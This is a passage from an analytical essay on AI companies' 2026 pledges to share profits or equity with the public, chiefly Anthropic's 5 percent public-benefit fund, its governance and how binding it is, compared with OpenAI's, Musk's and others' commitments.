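| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

The first reading seems more likely, because few companies would offer 41 percent. Under that reading, if Anthropic's value rose from 1,000 to 1,500, the fund's stake could rise from 50 to 105, giving the fund 55 of the 500 gained, or 11 percent. That share is higher than the 9.8 percent average rate in the Windfall Clause's worked example, and it applies at a much lower level of profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. At that rate, Anthropic would make about $7 billion of profit a year and owe nothing under the Windfall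 Clause.

But the board doesn't have to add anything. Fortune reported that the shares were about 45 percent above the $83 offer price on December 4, so the first decision could come soon if that price turns out to be the baseline.

Anthropic's founders and employees have made personal pledges too. Before the fund existed, the company's seven co-founders had promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Anthropic says roughly 20 percent of its shares, including the fund's, will go to public purposes. The personal pledges and the matching presumably account for most of the 15 percent outside the fund.

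Anthropic has also made smaller, more specific commitments. It has set aside $200 million to study and respond to AI's economic effects. Its Claude Corps program pays its members and gives at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each, along with free use of Anthropic's models.

### The critics

Most of the criticism concerns how little Anthropic has specified. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the fund but told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract." Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, saw mainly "an intention to do things in the future." The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused the company of seeking public favor while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

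Some of the criticism is about the fund's legal form, a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. A private foundation generally has to distribute 5 percent of its assets each year, which would be about $4.4 billion on $88 billion. An LLC has no such minimum and can disclose less. Anthropic chose the form to be able to switch between kinds of giving, and Mittendorf agrees that an LLC can pay individuals in ways that a charity can't. That flexibility could help the fund send money to people who lose their jobs, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the public is benefiting.

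Anthropic also can't claim a tax deduction until it moves shares to a public charity, so the fund gives it no tax break for money it keeps.

### Who controls the fund?

The fund needs stockholder approval, but ordinary investors would have little power over the vote if it takes place under Anthropic's new rules. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a single special share that gives the co-founders 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote. They could therefore approve the fund alone if it needed only an ordinary majority. In mid-November, the Associated Press still described the 5 percent as pledged (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

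Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the stakes of two of the largest owners, Amazon and Google, at 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent, both in shares that carry no general vote. Google never made the commitment, but its holding would lose about a twentieth of its value if the fund gave away the full 5 percent. At a company valuation of $1.75 trillion, that loss would be nearly $12 billion.

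Anthropic's board matters more than its stockholders, because it decides whether to add shares and presumably oversees the LLC. Stockholders elect three of the seven directors in the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Existing trustees choose new ones, and one of the five trustee seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

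A board chosen mostly by people who don't profit from the shares should be more willing to give them away than a board chosen by investors. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will gain power as founders leave. So the people who made the promise may not be the ones who eventually decide how generous to be.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Experts told Ortutay that this leaves the company wide discretion over how to measure its benefit to society. Delaware law lets stockholders with a large enough holding sue if directors fail to balance the public purpose against investors' interests, but it doesn't give the public the same right. Most of the people who could sue own shares that would be worth less if the fund gave more away.

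### OpenAI's Foundation, Musk and everyone else

The OpenAI Foundation has already received its shares. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. At the June 2026 valuation, the same stake would have been worth about $220 billion, though new share sales may have reduced the foundation's percentage.

The OpenAI Foundation holds its shares in OpenAI for the public's benefit, but its spending is still small compared with what those shares are worth. When OpenAI restructured, it announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to protection against AI's risks. In 2026, as the Foundation expanded its grantmaking, it committed $1 billion, less than 1 percent of what its stake was worth the previous October. It may have good reasons to start slowly, since selling many shares before OpenAI goes public could be difficult and a new grantmaker can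 waste money by spending too fast.

Elon Musk pledged on October 19 to donate some of his shares in SpaceX, which now also develops AI. Pollard and Grantham-Philips write that he has mostly avoided traditional philanthropy. The pledge is personal, so it doesn't require SpaceX or its other shareholders to give up anything.

The pledges of shares and profit that Pollard and Grantham-Philips surveyed in October include none from Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. In a letter published with Google's 2004 share offering, however, its founders wrote that they intended to give a foundation about 1 percent of the company's equity and profits "in some form." Google later did much of this philanthropic work through Google.org, a division of the company, for much the same reason that Anthropic chose an LLC. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also uses an LLC, but for his personal philanthropy,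 not Meta's profits.

The leading Chinese developers share technology instead of money when they release open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open release is harder to undo than Anthropic's fund, because a developer can't realistically take back a model that people have already downloaded. But the benefit goes mainly to people and companies with the computers to run the model, and the developer could stop releasing new models just as they became valuable enough to produce a windfall.

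### The commitments side by side

| Offer or commitment | Unilateral or conditional | Can it be undone? | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wealth fund paper | Policy proposal | Nothing promised yet | Governments | The public |
| OpenAI's reported 5% offer | Tied to similar stakes from rivals | Yes, until there is a signed deal or a law | OpenAI, its rivals and the government | The public |
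| Sanders's bill | Compulsory if passed | Only by Congress or the courts | Congress | The American public |
| Anthropic's fund | Unilateral, but needs stockholder approval | Probably, while the LLC holds the shares | Anthropic's board | Not yet specified |
| Anthropic founders' 80% pledge | Unilateral | Probably, until they donate | Each founder | Causes the founders choose |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Completed | With difficulty | The Foundation's board | Recipients of its grants |
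| Musk's pledge | Unilateral | Yes, until the donation | Musk | Not yet specified |
| Open-weight releases | Unilateral | Not for models already released | Each developer | Anyone able to run them |

### Is OpenAI's plan an assurance contract?

Like an assurance contract, OpenAI's reported offer involves similar contributions from rivals. But an offer made in private talks binds nobody, even if every rival likes it. Congress could turn the plan into something close to an assurance contract by passing a law that takes effect once a given number of developers have transferred their shares.

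Stakes in the company also change why a firm would want rivals to join. In the contest model with three firms, if only one firm pledged 5 percent of the prize, it would lose about 18 percent of its expected payoff. If all three did, each would lose 5 percent. This is a strong argument for acting together, but only when the pledge is a continuing one that makes winning less valuable to the signer.

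A completed gift of shares, by contrast, gives a company no reason to compete less hard. Suppose OpenAI gives away 5 of its 100 shares today. A new investor can then buy shares at the market price and receive the same return per share as every other shareholder, including the public fund. OpenAI's existing owners are 5 percent poorer, but the next dollar invested in the company earns what it would have earned without the gift. Signing alone therefore costs OpenAI about 5 percent rather than 18.

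OpenAI's owners would still want rivals to pay, because otherwise the owners would pay alone to calm the public while Anthropic and Google also benefited. Requiring rivals to pay therefore seems more useful for preventing free riding than for keeping OpenAI from losing the race.

Anthropic's promise of further shares reduces new investors' gains. If the company's value rises by 50 percent and the fund then gives away another 2 percent of the shares, an investor gains about 47 percent instead of 50. That probably isn't enough to drive many investors to a rival, but the cost would recur at each step.

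Giving away the same percentage would also cost some developers more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly AI businesses, while Google's parent company earns much of its money from advertising. If AI made up a quarter of a parent company's value, giving away 5 percent of the parent would cost as much as giving away 20 percent of its AI business. Google might therefore refuse terms that its two closest rivals could accept, and if the plan needed all three leading developers, that refusal would block it despite their small number. A stake in the AI business alone would be fairer, but Google would have to separate that business from the rest of the company or at least agree on its value.

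Anthropic's fund doesn't clearly satisfy OpenAI's condition. The percentage is the same, but Anthropic would put the shares in its own LLC, while OpenAI was reportedly discussing stakes for the public. If OpenAI copied Anthropic, both could say they had committed 5 percent without giving the public any shares.

### Is Anthropic's fund binding?

Suppose outside investors hold 95 of Anthropic's shares and a fund, an LLC that Anthropic owns, holds the other 5. Because the investors own Anthropic, they still indirectly own all 100 shares. They lose something only when the LLC transfers shares, or money from selling them, to someone else.

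The fund therefore looks like an outright transfer of shares but currently works more like a public pledge. No charity owns the shares, and no named group is entitled to them. Unless the fund's rules prevent it, a future board could close the LLC and cancel the shares. KSL reports that Anthropic promised to publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months, so the company could still add such rules. The simplest improvement would be to give an independent body ownership of the shares or a veto over taking them back.

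Anthropic would face almost no legal penalty for spending slowly while it owns the LLC. It would mainly risk its reputation with staff, customers and governments. That reputation may matter a lot now, when the company has close rivals and depends on employees who care about its mission, but it would matter less if Anthropic gained a long lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly."

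Independent guardians wouldn't guarantee success either. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board meant to protect its social mission. After years of conflict, its parent company, Unilever, spun off all its ice cream businesses, so the board could no longer impose costs on Unilever (Fortune, June 2026). An AI developer could similarly avoid sharing its gains by selling or spinning off its most profitable business, unless the fund's stake followed that business.

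Larks's objection to the Windfall Clause applies more strongly to Anthropic's fund, because Anthropic hasn't named the recipients. An executive who owns 2 percent of the company and helps control a fund with 5 percent would lose 2 cents for every dollar of shares the fund gives away. If directing that dollar is worth more than 2 cents to the executive, the fund makes winning the AI race more attractive. A founder with the same stake who plans to donate 80 percent of their wealth would give up less than half a cent of private spending per dollar. This helps explain why the founders were willing to sign, but it also gives less reason to hope that the pledge would make them race less hard.

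### Why did the offers come in 2026?

The timing of the offers fits the political threat fairly well. OpenAI's reported offer came about a month after Sanders's proposal, and Anthropic announced its fund 16 days before the November midterm elections. Axios had noted in June that Democrats, who were listening to growing public anger about AI, might retake Congress. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, also connected the fund to increasingly negative public reactions. This pattern resembles pre-emption, the theory that companies restrain themselves to discourage a law. But OpenAI published its wealth fund paper in April, before the Sanders proposal, and Anthropic's founders had made their 80 percent pledge by January, so the threat may have affected the size and timing of the offers more than the underlying idea.

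Anthropic's share offering fits the timing of its fund even better. The company announced the fund eight days before publishing its prospectus. It closed the offering on November 20, after investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement helped investors "know what they're buying." If Anthropic had waited until after the offering, new shareholders could have complained that it was giving away value they had just paid for.

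Announcing the pledge first could also have cost Anthropic money. If investors had expected the fund to give away all its shares and thought they would get nothing in return, the $83 share price would have been about 5 percent less than they would otherwise have paid, a difference of nearly $5 billion across 1.127 billion shares. No one can know what investors would have paid without the fund, but the pledge didn't stop Anthropic from raising money. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, had blamed their company's profit cap for making investment harder to attract. This suggests that investors accept a small, flexible commitment much more easily than a cap. They may also have given Anthropic's pledge little weight because the board controls it.

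There is less evidence that rivalry prompted the pledges. Musk's pledge came one day after Anthropic's announcement and could be a response to it, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips write that he pledged "as recently as Monday," which implies that he had done so before. OpenAI and Anthropic may have chosen similar percentages because they were competing for goodwill, or because 5 percent sounds generous and shareholders can afford it.

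Profits explain little about who made promises. Google and Meta earn far more than Anthropic, yet the new pledges came from companies that were preparing to sell shares or had a legal duty to consider the public, and from their founders. The comparison covers very few companies, which also differ in age, ownership and dependence on AI. The number of leading developers hardly changed during 2026, so the year's pledges can't show whether they would have offered more or less with thirty competitors. OpenAI plans a public offering in 2027, which will provide one more case. If it makes a firm commitment beforehand even though the threat from Congress has faded, the offering will look like a more important motive than that threat.
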